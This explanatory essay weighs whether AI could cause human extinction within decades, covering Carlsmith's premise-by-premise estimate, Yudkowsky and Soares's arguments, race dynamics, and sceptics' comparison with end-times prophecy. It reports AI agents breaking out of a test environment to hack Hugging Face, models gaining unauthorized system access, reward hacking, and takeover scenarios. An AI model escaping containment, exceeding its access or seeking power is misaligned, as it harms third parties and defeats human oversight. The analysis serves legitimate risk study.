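# Could machines destroy humanity within decades, or is the fear another end-times prophecy?

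## The question and the terms it needs

The idea that machines could wipe out humanity is older than the computer. For most of its history, it was novelists, philosophers and a small circle of computer scientists who discussed it, and it reached the wider American public only in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social platform X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text.

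Coxon's post, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He mostly reported other people's views of the danger. He wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...", and that he had heard executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. He gave no probability and did not describe how everyone would die. He also did not allege any particular misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he offered no proof and no examples that a regulator could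 act on. That complaint is partly fair, because the post is weak evidence that AI could kill everyone this decade, though it is decent evidence that some people inside the laboratories believe it could.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), then wrote that Coxon was correct. His personal estimate was a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, which runs to 2036, while Coxon's window ran to 2030. Several news reports left out that Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low. He worries about a far more capable system arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. He said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

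Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Members of Congress from both parties called for action. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes parents raising the subject with a congressman at a field hockey game and a Miami congregation raising it at Bible study; traffic to the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, a record for the page. Some people thought the exchange was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

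Others had resigned with similar warnings and drawn far less notice. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* mentions William Saunders, who told a Senate committee in 2024 why he had left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's post probably drew more notice because its readers had recent incidents in mind. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

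By the end of the month 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That doesn't measure how likely they think the threat is, since someone can be very concerned about a 2% risk of death. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The Journal's reporters called it a fringe opinion among industry experts that AI *will* lead to extinction. Neither Hubinger, who gave a figure, nor Coxon, who said "could", is committed to that opinion.

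### Five questions that the dispute runs together

"Could AI kill everyone within decades?" sounds like one question. It contains at least five, and people who disagree about the answer often disagree about different ones:

- Can machines exist that outdo people at nearly all mental work?
- If so, how soon?
- Would such machines turn on people?
- If they did, could they succeed in killing everyone?
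- Will something else come first, such as a nuclear war?

For anyone willing to think in probabilities, the questions fit together by multiplication. Take the chance that machines, acting on their own, kill everyone by some given year:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{built in time}) \times P(\text{turn} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{succeed} \mid \text{turn})$$

The bar means "given that", and "built in time" covers the first two questions and the fifth, since a war that wrecks the chip factories would also keep the machines from being built in time. Two people can reach the same total from very different estimates, as some invented numbers show. The first person gives a 50% chance that the machines arrive, a 50% chance that they then turn on people, and a 40% chance that they then succeed, so the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%. The second gives chances of 95%, 15% and 70%, which also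 come to about 10%. News of faster progress in AI should alarm the first person a good deal but barely affect the second, who was already almost sure that the machines would arrive.

The public argument has three broad positions. Those who warn of the danger, including Hubinger and Coxon, think machines able and inclined to kill everyone could exist within decades, or sooner. Sceptics think the fear repeats old prophecies of the end, comes from fiction, or serves the companies that voice it. A third group thinks people will ruin themselves in war before any machine can destroy them.

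These claims do not directly contradict each other. The sceptics are criticising where the fear comes from, but a belief with a disreputable origin can still be true, though the origin may be a good reason to trust its holders less. The claim about war answers only the fifth question, so someone could accept it and still think Hubinger is right about what would happen in a world that stayed at peace. Mixed views are common. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* treats the percentages as guesswork and, for now, science fiction, but insists that the people who give them are sincere and that their warnings make terrible marketing.

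### Extinction, catastrophe and doom

Extinction means the death of every human being, although some forecasting studies count a population below 5,000 as extinction. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which would be more than 800 million deaths at today's population.

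An example shows how these terms differ. Suppose an AI system gains control of the world's power grids, factories and armies. If people win back control after a two-year war that kills a billion of them, that is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity still governs itself. If the system keeps control permanently, that is an existential catastrophe, even if it kills no one and everyone lives comfortably. If the system kills everyone, that is extinction and therefore an existential catastrophe. It is also a global catastrophe unless the deaths are spread over many decades.

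The distinctions matter because speakers switch between these terms, sometimes in a single statement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes the passage among estimates of human extinction. Under that condition, Christiano expects an existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of control, but says only that a global catastrophe short of extinction, the death of most people, could follow.

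The meaning of p(doom) varies in the same way. The term is the field's half-joking shorthand for a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover many outcomes. News stories tend to set the two numbers side by side, although they are estimates of different things. Forecasting researchers try to avoid this problem by defining the event in advance. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the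 world's population, once for any cause and once for AI as the direct cause.

A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that current models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", but a system can be superhuman in many areas without being superintelligent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term and sets a lower bar. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, explains it as AI able to match or exceed humans in most tasks.

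Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. The Hugging Face break-in is a small, real case. According to Big Technology, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to exploit the site's security gaps in pursuit of a testing goal. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well on a test without hacking another company. The agents did not need to be hostile toward Hugging Face to do this.

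### Three meanings of "deliberately"

People who ask whether a machine would deliberately destroy humanity tend to picture one that sets out to do it. Researchers who warn of extinction often picture something else, so we need to distinguish the possible meanings of "deliberately".

In the simplest case, a machine sets out to kill people. It might do so as an end in itself, like the vengeful computers in films, or as a means to some other goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example of the second kind to the news agency AFP in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. He said that a future AI out of human control could use robots to make and spread new pathogens if it found that people were obstructing its goals. Such an AI would plan the killing but have no grudge against people, and would leave them alone if they were not in its way.

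A machine might instead accept human death as a side effect. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future, outlined this kind of scenario in IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). In it, AI systems acquire resources to pursue their own goals and end up replacing humans. Similarly, a builder who drains a marsh to put up houses knows that the frogs will die and drains it anyway. Whether the builder kills them "deliberately" depends on how the word is defined, but the frogs die even if the builder bears them no ill will.

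Finally, people may use AI as a weapon. For example, a terrorist group could have an AI system design a virus, or a government could use one to attack an enemy's infrastructure. The intent to kill is entirely human, and the system may be perfectly aligned with the person giving it orders. This danger doesn't require the system to disobey anyone, so the multiplication above doesn't cover it and it needs a separate estimate.

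Those who warn of extinction by AI mostly mean that it would kill people as a side effect or as a step toward another goal. Sceptics who trace the fear to fiction have their strongest case against the idea of a machine whose ultimate goal is to kill people, but showing that storytellers invented that machine does little to answer Grace or Russell. Those who expect war first mean that people would kill people, with AI as one weapon among others or with no AI at all. Most of the public seems closer to this last group. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ordering. Russell would partly agree, since he thinks human misuse is the greater risk for the next year or two.

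Official categories are slightly different. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, separates malicious use, where someone intends the harm, from malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters. A machine that killed people on its own initiative would presumably count as a malfunction, whatever its goal. Some scenarios are hard to classify under any such division because both people and machines cause the harm. Russell, for example, also imagines an AI that hacks into early-warning systems and tricks people into firing the missiles that start a nuclear war.

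### A short history of the fear

Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kind of life that was evolving far faster than any animal, and concluded that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He urged a war to the death against machines before that could happen, though it is hard to tell how seriously. He foresaw humanity domesticated, well fed but no longer in charge, which today would be called an existential catastrophe without extinction.

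The idea of robots killing off humanity came from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in Prague in 1920. The play also introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are manufactured workers who revolt and deliberately kill every human being except one. Many later stories follow the same plot.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. That machine could then design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Hubinger's worry about recursive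 self-improvement is recognizably the same idea, except that the machine's docility is now in doubt.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, shifted the argument from machines revolting to machines causing harm as a side effect of pursuing their goals. He argued that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. He also argued that agents with very different goals would all find survival, resources and power useful, a thesis called instrumental convergence. If both claims are right, a machine could become dangerous without hating people or wanting freedom.

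By 2023 the heads of the companies building AI were publicly endorsing the concern. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls for making the prevention of human extinction from AI a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures from executives, researchers and engineers. The statement gives no date or probability and doesn't specify whether machines or people using them would cause the extinction, which is probably part of why so many could sign it.

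## The case that machines could destroy humanity within decades

Most people who fear extinction by AI make some version of this argument. People can build systems that outperform humans at nearly all mental work, and may do so soon. Those systems will pursue goals, and nobody yet knows how to set them reliably. A system with the wrong goals could overpower humanity, and competition will push somebody to deploy one anyway.

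The best-known statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research organisation in Berkeley, and Soares is its president.

### The premises and the reasons for them

The case for superhuman machines starts with the claim that human brains are badly suited to science. Rob Bensinger, who edited Soares's 2022 post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argued in a comment on it that evolution never selected people for mathematics or physics, and that the average person cannot quickly multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed some 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after playing against itself for about 72 hours. Because Go has fixed rules and needs no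 laboratory, Bensinger called this a strong hint about science, not a proof. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* lists several advantages, including speed, mathematical ability and the ability to add hardware, and argues that any one of them would let a machine pull ahead.

People who accept the rest of the argument disagree about dates. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio expects major risks within five to ten years. Others allow several decades. The argument doesn't depend on a particular year, but if the machines arrive early, there will be less time to work out how to control them.

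An AI system's "goal" in this argument is whatever its behaviour steers toward, which requires no feelings or free will. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) objects that AI models are tools that do only what people tell them to do, but it also describes a program trained to collect points in a racing game that learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Companies want AI that can run a whole project, which means keeping to an aim and finding ways around obstacles. Bengio worries that such a system would adopt its own survival as a subgoal (an instance of instrumental convergence). He has founded LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to build AI that does not act as an agent.

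The argument depends most on the premise that nobody can reliably set a machine's goals. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains this premise by describing how developers make a model. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. An automated process then adjusts the weights repeatedly to make good answers more likely. The resulting model works, but the developers can't tell from the weights what its aims are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant without knowing any genetics.

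They expect such a process to produce drives that lead to the rewarded behaviour during training but not afterwards. Evolution favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which left them with a taste for sweetness that their descendants now satisfy with sucralose, which contains no energy. Developers who reward a model for winning human approval might similarly produce a system whose drives are best satisfied by something far removed from human welfare.

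This analogy is weaker than it looks, because AI developers can watch for the divergence and try to prevent it, while evolution did neither. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in his replies to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

*The problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject from MIRI, makes the separate argument that most goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life, so not knowing which goal it will have is no reason to think good outcomes are as likely as bad ones. Not knowing which lottery numbers will come up, for example, doesn't give someone even odds of winning. The argument seems right, but training does not pick at random from all possible goals. Developers discard models that visibly misbehave, and Carlsmith thinks that selecting hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The remaining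 worry is power-seeking that never shows during training.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would win a fight against humanity, much as Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, would win a game against a human player. They call predicting its victory an "easy call", even though its individual moves are "hard calls". They think even a machine no smarter than a moderately gifted genius would win, because it could think faster, work without rest and copy itself almost at once, whereas a human adult takes about 20 years to produce.

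The comparison with chess leaves out the starting position. A grandmaster who begins a queen ahead can beat Stockfish, and people would begin this contest controlling the power stations, the factories and the army. How long they kept that advantage would depend on how much of that control they had already handed to automated systems.

### How strongly its holders believe it

Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques, according to *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (The reviewer would insert "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees.) On the book's companion site, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that the book's title is meant as a warning, like one given to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, and does not express complete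 certainty. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Evan Hubinger think there is a substantial danger of human extinction but don't expect it to happen. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance at 10% to 20% within three decades. Hubinger puts it above 10% within one decade. Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that some outcomes, including extinction, are so bad that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. Someone could therefore agree with Bengio about what to do while thinking that Yudkowsky and Soares are wildly overconfident.

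Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano focus on what follows if people build superintelligence before they know how to control it. In a 2014 passage that Brookings quotes, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Christiano's prediction of a permanent loss of control is also conditional. The two statements leave open how likely the condition is to be met, so an optimist who expects researchers to solve the control problem in time can accept both.

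The percentages therefore need to be converted before anyone compares them. Suppose a person puts the chance of extinction by AI within ten years at 10%, and the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence in those years at 40%. That person thinks extinction has a 25% chance if someone builds it, and 25% is the figure to compare with the book's claim. It is still far from 90%, but closer than 10% is.

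### Carlsmith's six numbers

In April 2021 Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, published "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?". He gave each step of the argument its own probability, so critics can say exactly which step they think is wrong. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. They can fall well short of superintelligence.

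Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column has the figures Soares produced when Carlsmith asked for comments.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith's running product | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 90% |
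| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

The result covers existential catastrophe of any kind, so the chance of extinction alone would be lower on these figures. Soares's figures multiply to about 69%.

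Carlsmith's doubts mostly concern the two rows where he wrote 40%. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but thought it might be much easier to build one that behaves acceptably in the circumstances it actually meets, with people monitoring it and able to restrict it. He also thought that ordinary testing would catch many failures. On the step from great damage to permanent defeat, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far from ending human power.

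The total also depends most on these two rows. Replacing Carlsmith's figures in them with Soares's 90% and 95% raises the total from 5% to about 27%, while setting both to 10% lowers it to 0.3%. Faster progress in AI affects the total much less. Raising the first premise from 65% to 95% only brings it to about 7.5%.

Carlsmith treated the 5% as a rough estimate. When he tried low and high values throughout, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried more generally that the scenario seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, since such visions are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned.

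In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic destroys the entire future of the human species. The newer figure has no end date and covers more than the six premises, so it doesn't directly update the old one, but he wrote that working out the most promising plan for alignment in detail had made him more pessimistic.

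Much of Carlsmith's disagreement with Soares is about whether people would get a warning they could use. Carlsmith expected increasingly severe failures that would prompt recalls, laws and treaties. If a rogue system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he thought the world would respond with research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares doubted that such an event would happen, because he thinks there is only a very narrow range of ability in which a system could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone. He also thought people would waste the warning, as he believes they wasted the one from COVID-19. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, comparatively small disasters that led several countries to cut back on nuclear power.

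Other pairs of opponents disagree on the same point. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses an ensemble of language models to extract the premises behind opinions on AI voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compares Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who considers the danger overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what current AI can do. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each new attack, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that people could not learn from extinction the way security engineers learn from a break-in.

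### Does multiplying premises understate the risk?

Soares also objected to the method of multiplying probabilities, because a person who wants to look reasonable tends to give each premise a probability near 50%. With $n$ premises, the product is then near $1/2^n$ whatever the subject, which is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that the format had produced it.

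Believers in this "multiple-stage fallacy" often cite the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. If he was a much better campaigner than Silver thought, surviving the first stages was strong evidence that he would survive the later ones, and the later probabilities should have been far above 50%.

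A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a company's testers and a government regulator each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous system. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both miss it. But suppose the reason for the 50% is that nobody knows whether the institutions of the day are careful or careless. If they are careful, each misses the system 10% of the time, and if they are careless, 90%. The chance that both miss it is then

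$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.41$$

Once the testers have missed it, the institutions are probably careless, and the chance that the regulator misses it too is 82%. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if the second one is 82%, but people may write 50% again because they don't really imagine that the first failure has happened. Carlsmith had warned of this bias in his report, and he told Soares that because of it he was considering a higher probability for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to total defeat.

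There may also be several routes to disaster. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive, and Carlsmith's estimate includes neither possibility. He called it a lower bound, though he doubted that the missing routes account for most of the risk. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related objection, that Carlsmith asks how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe when he should ask how likely they are to reach a state in which one is very improbable. Humanity could avoid a catastrophe through 2070 and still be at risk afterward.

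Soares's 2022 post instead lists what must go right. For people to survive, he argues, researchers must solve alignment in time, the leading company must recognise a real solution, rivals must not pressure it into acting too soon, and governments must not get in the way. In his comments to Carlsmith, he showed how such requirements combine to lower the odds. If survival depends on three requirements, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving.

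But Soares uses the same trick in the other direction. He concedes that his requirements are correlated, so a civilization competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. His list also supports a high probability of doom only if failing any single item is nearly always fatal, which needs an argument for each item. Carlsmith replied that people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or that mediocre researchers might solve an alignment problem that turned out to be easy. The choice of which side has to meet all the requirements largely determines the answer, so I'd put little weight on either total and much more on the reasons behind the individual rows.

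### What a vivid story can hide

A critic can also make the opposite complaint, that a good story makes a chain of guesses feel like one solid fact. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Forecasters who were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave higher estimates than those who were asked only about a break. But an invasion and a break can't be likelier than a break alone, which could happen with or without an invasion. The added detail made the event easier to imagine.

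*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long fictional account of an AI takeover, so the complaint is natural. Lawfare finds the book's prose persuasive but its central thesis unproven, because the thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reader of Soares's 2022 post made the point more sharply. Soares had listed many things that must go right, but he had treated it as nearly certain, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would beat humanity if it tried.

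Unstated premises are common on all sides. In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the conclusions, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims unspoken. This is a good reason to prefer Carlsmith's format for finding mistakes, whatever its faults for producing an estimate.

### People and orangutans

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to what people have done to other species. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. Although an orangutan is much stronger than a person, orangutans cannot stop this because people are more intelligent. They argue that machines more intelligent than people would put humanity in the orangutans' position.

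The analogy with orangutans shows that a more capable species can ruin a less capable one without malice, but it has several problems as a forecast. Orangutans did not design humans, test them or keep the power to switch them off. Human dominance also came from large groups with accumulated knowledge, and a person alone in a forest might not be a match for an orangutan. A machine that outperforms the best individual would still face governments, companies and armies, equipped with whatever AI they still control. Orangutans are endangered but still exist, and rats have benefited from human civilization, so the history of other species is better evidence that people could lose control than that they would all die.

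Some of the differences favour the machines, though. People cannot copy themselves or restore themselves from a backup, and an AI may not need food, clean air or a habitable climate. In the same BBC interview, Hinton could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and he said evolution had done a great deal of work to make that possible. His example suggests that such control is rare, but also that it can exist when something has shaped the more intelligent being to care. The analogy doesn't show whether developers can make an AI care in that way, which is the alignment problem.

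### Why people who fear the technology build it

If the people building AI believe any of this, their behaviour seems bizarre. Carlsmith, for example, joined Anthropic in November 2025 while believing that the company has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment. He wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of them to try. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, and the only viable justification he sees is that somebody else may build it anyway.

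He thinks a company that takes the danger seriously can do some good at the front of the race, for example by studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He admits that people who just want to take part can abuse the same reasoning, and that salaries and shares can distort judgment. An outsider cannot easily tell good uses of this argument from bad ones.

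People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it may be less hopeless than that. In his example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back.

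Suppose, using invented values, that the future is worth 100 to you if your country dominates, 60 if the rival does, 80 if the two share power, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to you, where 0.5 is the chance of survival, and holding back is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, so you hold back too. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 60 = 24. Rushing gives you an even chance of finishing first, so it is worth the average of 50 and 24, which is 37, and you rush. Each side's best choice is therefore to do what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

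The hopeful result depends on both sides believing in the danger. If a government puts its risk of causing extinction at 20% instead of 50%, it values rushing at 80 and holding back at 72, so it will rush even if its rival holds back. The rival's best reply is then to rush too, however dangerous it thinks rushing is. One player who doubts the risk is therefore enough to start the race, and Carlsmith acknowledges that some real actors probably do doubt it.

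A company can also slow down alone. If it is ahead, it can use its lead for safety work until its competitors catch up. If it drops out, they carry on. Katja Grace complained in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people in the field met the enormous difficulties of technical alignment with enthusiasm but treated the difficulties of slowing down as a reason not to try. That attitude has begun to change at the top of the industry. In a statement quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the companies share safety standards, and called on governments to make international coordination a top priority.

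## The case that the fear is prophecy, fiction or salesmanship

Many sceptics think that people who build a technology while saying it could kill everyone are revealing something about themselves. On this view, people who fear extinction are repeating an old religious story, have absorbed too many films, or have something to sell. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, one meant to explain why people would believe in the danger even if it didn't exist. A sceptic can make it without refuting any premise of the argument for extinction.

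### The likeness to religious prophecy

Millenarians believe that the present world will soon end and a transformed one will replace it. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, noticed in the early 2000s that some writers on AI described the future in much the same way. He published an article in 2008 and a book in 2010, both called *Apocalyptic AI*. As he explains in The Journal's *AI Apocalypse?*, early Christians expected God to give them a new world and glorious new bodies. Writers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil replaced God with supposed cosmic laws of science but kept the glorious future. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, and he eventually said yes when a reporter asked whether AI was his religion.

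The comparison extends beyond optimists like Kurzweil to people who expect disaster. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by a higher power, and paradise. In the AI version, people have flawed bodies and limited minds, and technologists foretell a superintelligence. Machines take people's jobs, a misaligned system threatens everyone, the researchers who solve alignment save the world, and abundance follows. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of old, repressed anxieties.

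These stages are loose enough to fit true warnings too. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An astronomer who had found an asteroid on course for Earth would tell a story with most of the same parts. The comparison counts against the fear of AI only if it rests on features that are common in false prophecies and rare in sound warnings.

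The fear may resemble prophecy in its timing. Prophets tend to predict the end within their own lifetime, and Coxon's window closes in 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036. This sense that the end is near is common. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, which two scholars cite in The Conversation, 39% of those polled in the United States believed they were living in the end times. But AI researchers base their dates on how fast their systems are improving, which outsiders can measure.

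Millenarian groups also usually believe that they are a chosen few, who alone see what is coming and who will be spared. AI researchers fit the part about special insight. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes an industry myth of super-smart men whose special genius is what makes AI so dangerous. The belief in being spared fits Kurzweil's followers better than Yudkowsky's. Thelot asks who could afford to upload their mind or leave the planet, which is a fair question about the AI paradise, but in the extinction scenario believers die along with everyone else.

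Warnings about AI most resemble end-times prophecy in the choice they present between total destruction and paradise. Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone by default, also thinks an aligned one could create a lasting utopia. Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, points out in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that both kinds of prophecy are conditional: some will be spared if they are faithful, or if engineers align AI with human values. He adds that some Christians find talk of the end reassuring because it puts them on the side of the power that will bring the end about.

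But some people who fear AI don't accept this stark choice. Carlsmith's premises allow for a disaster that ends after causing a trillion dollars in damage. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who helped organise a 2023 call to pause AI development, told the Associated Press that the scientific case for Kurzweil's kind of future is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

Shifting dates are harder to judge. The scenario *AI 2027* drew criticism from readers who took its title as a prediction of the year of doom. An added note explains that 2027 had been its writers' single most likely year for the arrival of AGI, with medians from 2028 to 2032. A sceptic will see the note as the kind of qualification a prophet adds to a prophecy, though weather forecasters also give ranges and revise them as evidence comes in. Revisions would be more suspicious if they only ever moved the dates later,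 and only when one was about to pass.

### What happened to Dorothy Martin's followers

People who compare belief in AI doom to a cult often add that believers grow more fervent when the predicted day passes. That idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She announced that a great flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

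In their account, the group had made little effort to recruit before the date. When neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, Martin received a new message that the flood had been called off because her followers had spread so much light. Members who had shunned reporters now rushed to tell them the news. The researchers took this as evidence for Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people feel discomfort when a belief clashes with the facts and may relieve it by winning over others instead of dropping the belief.

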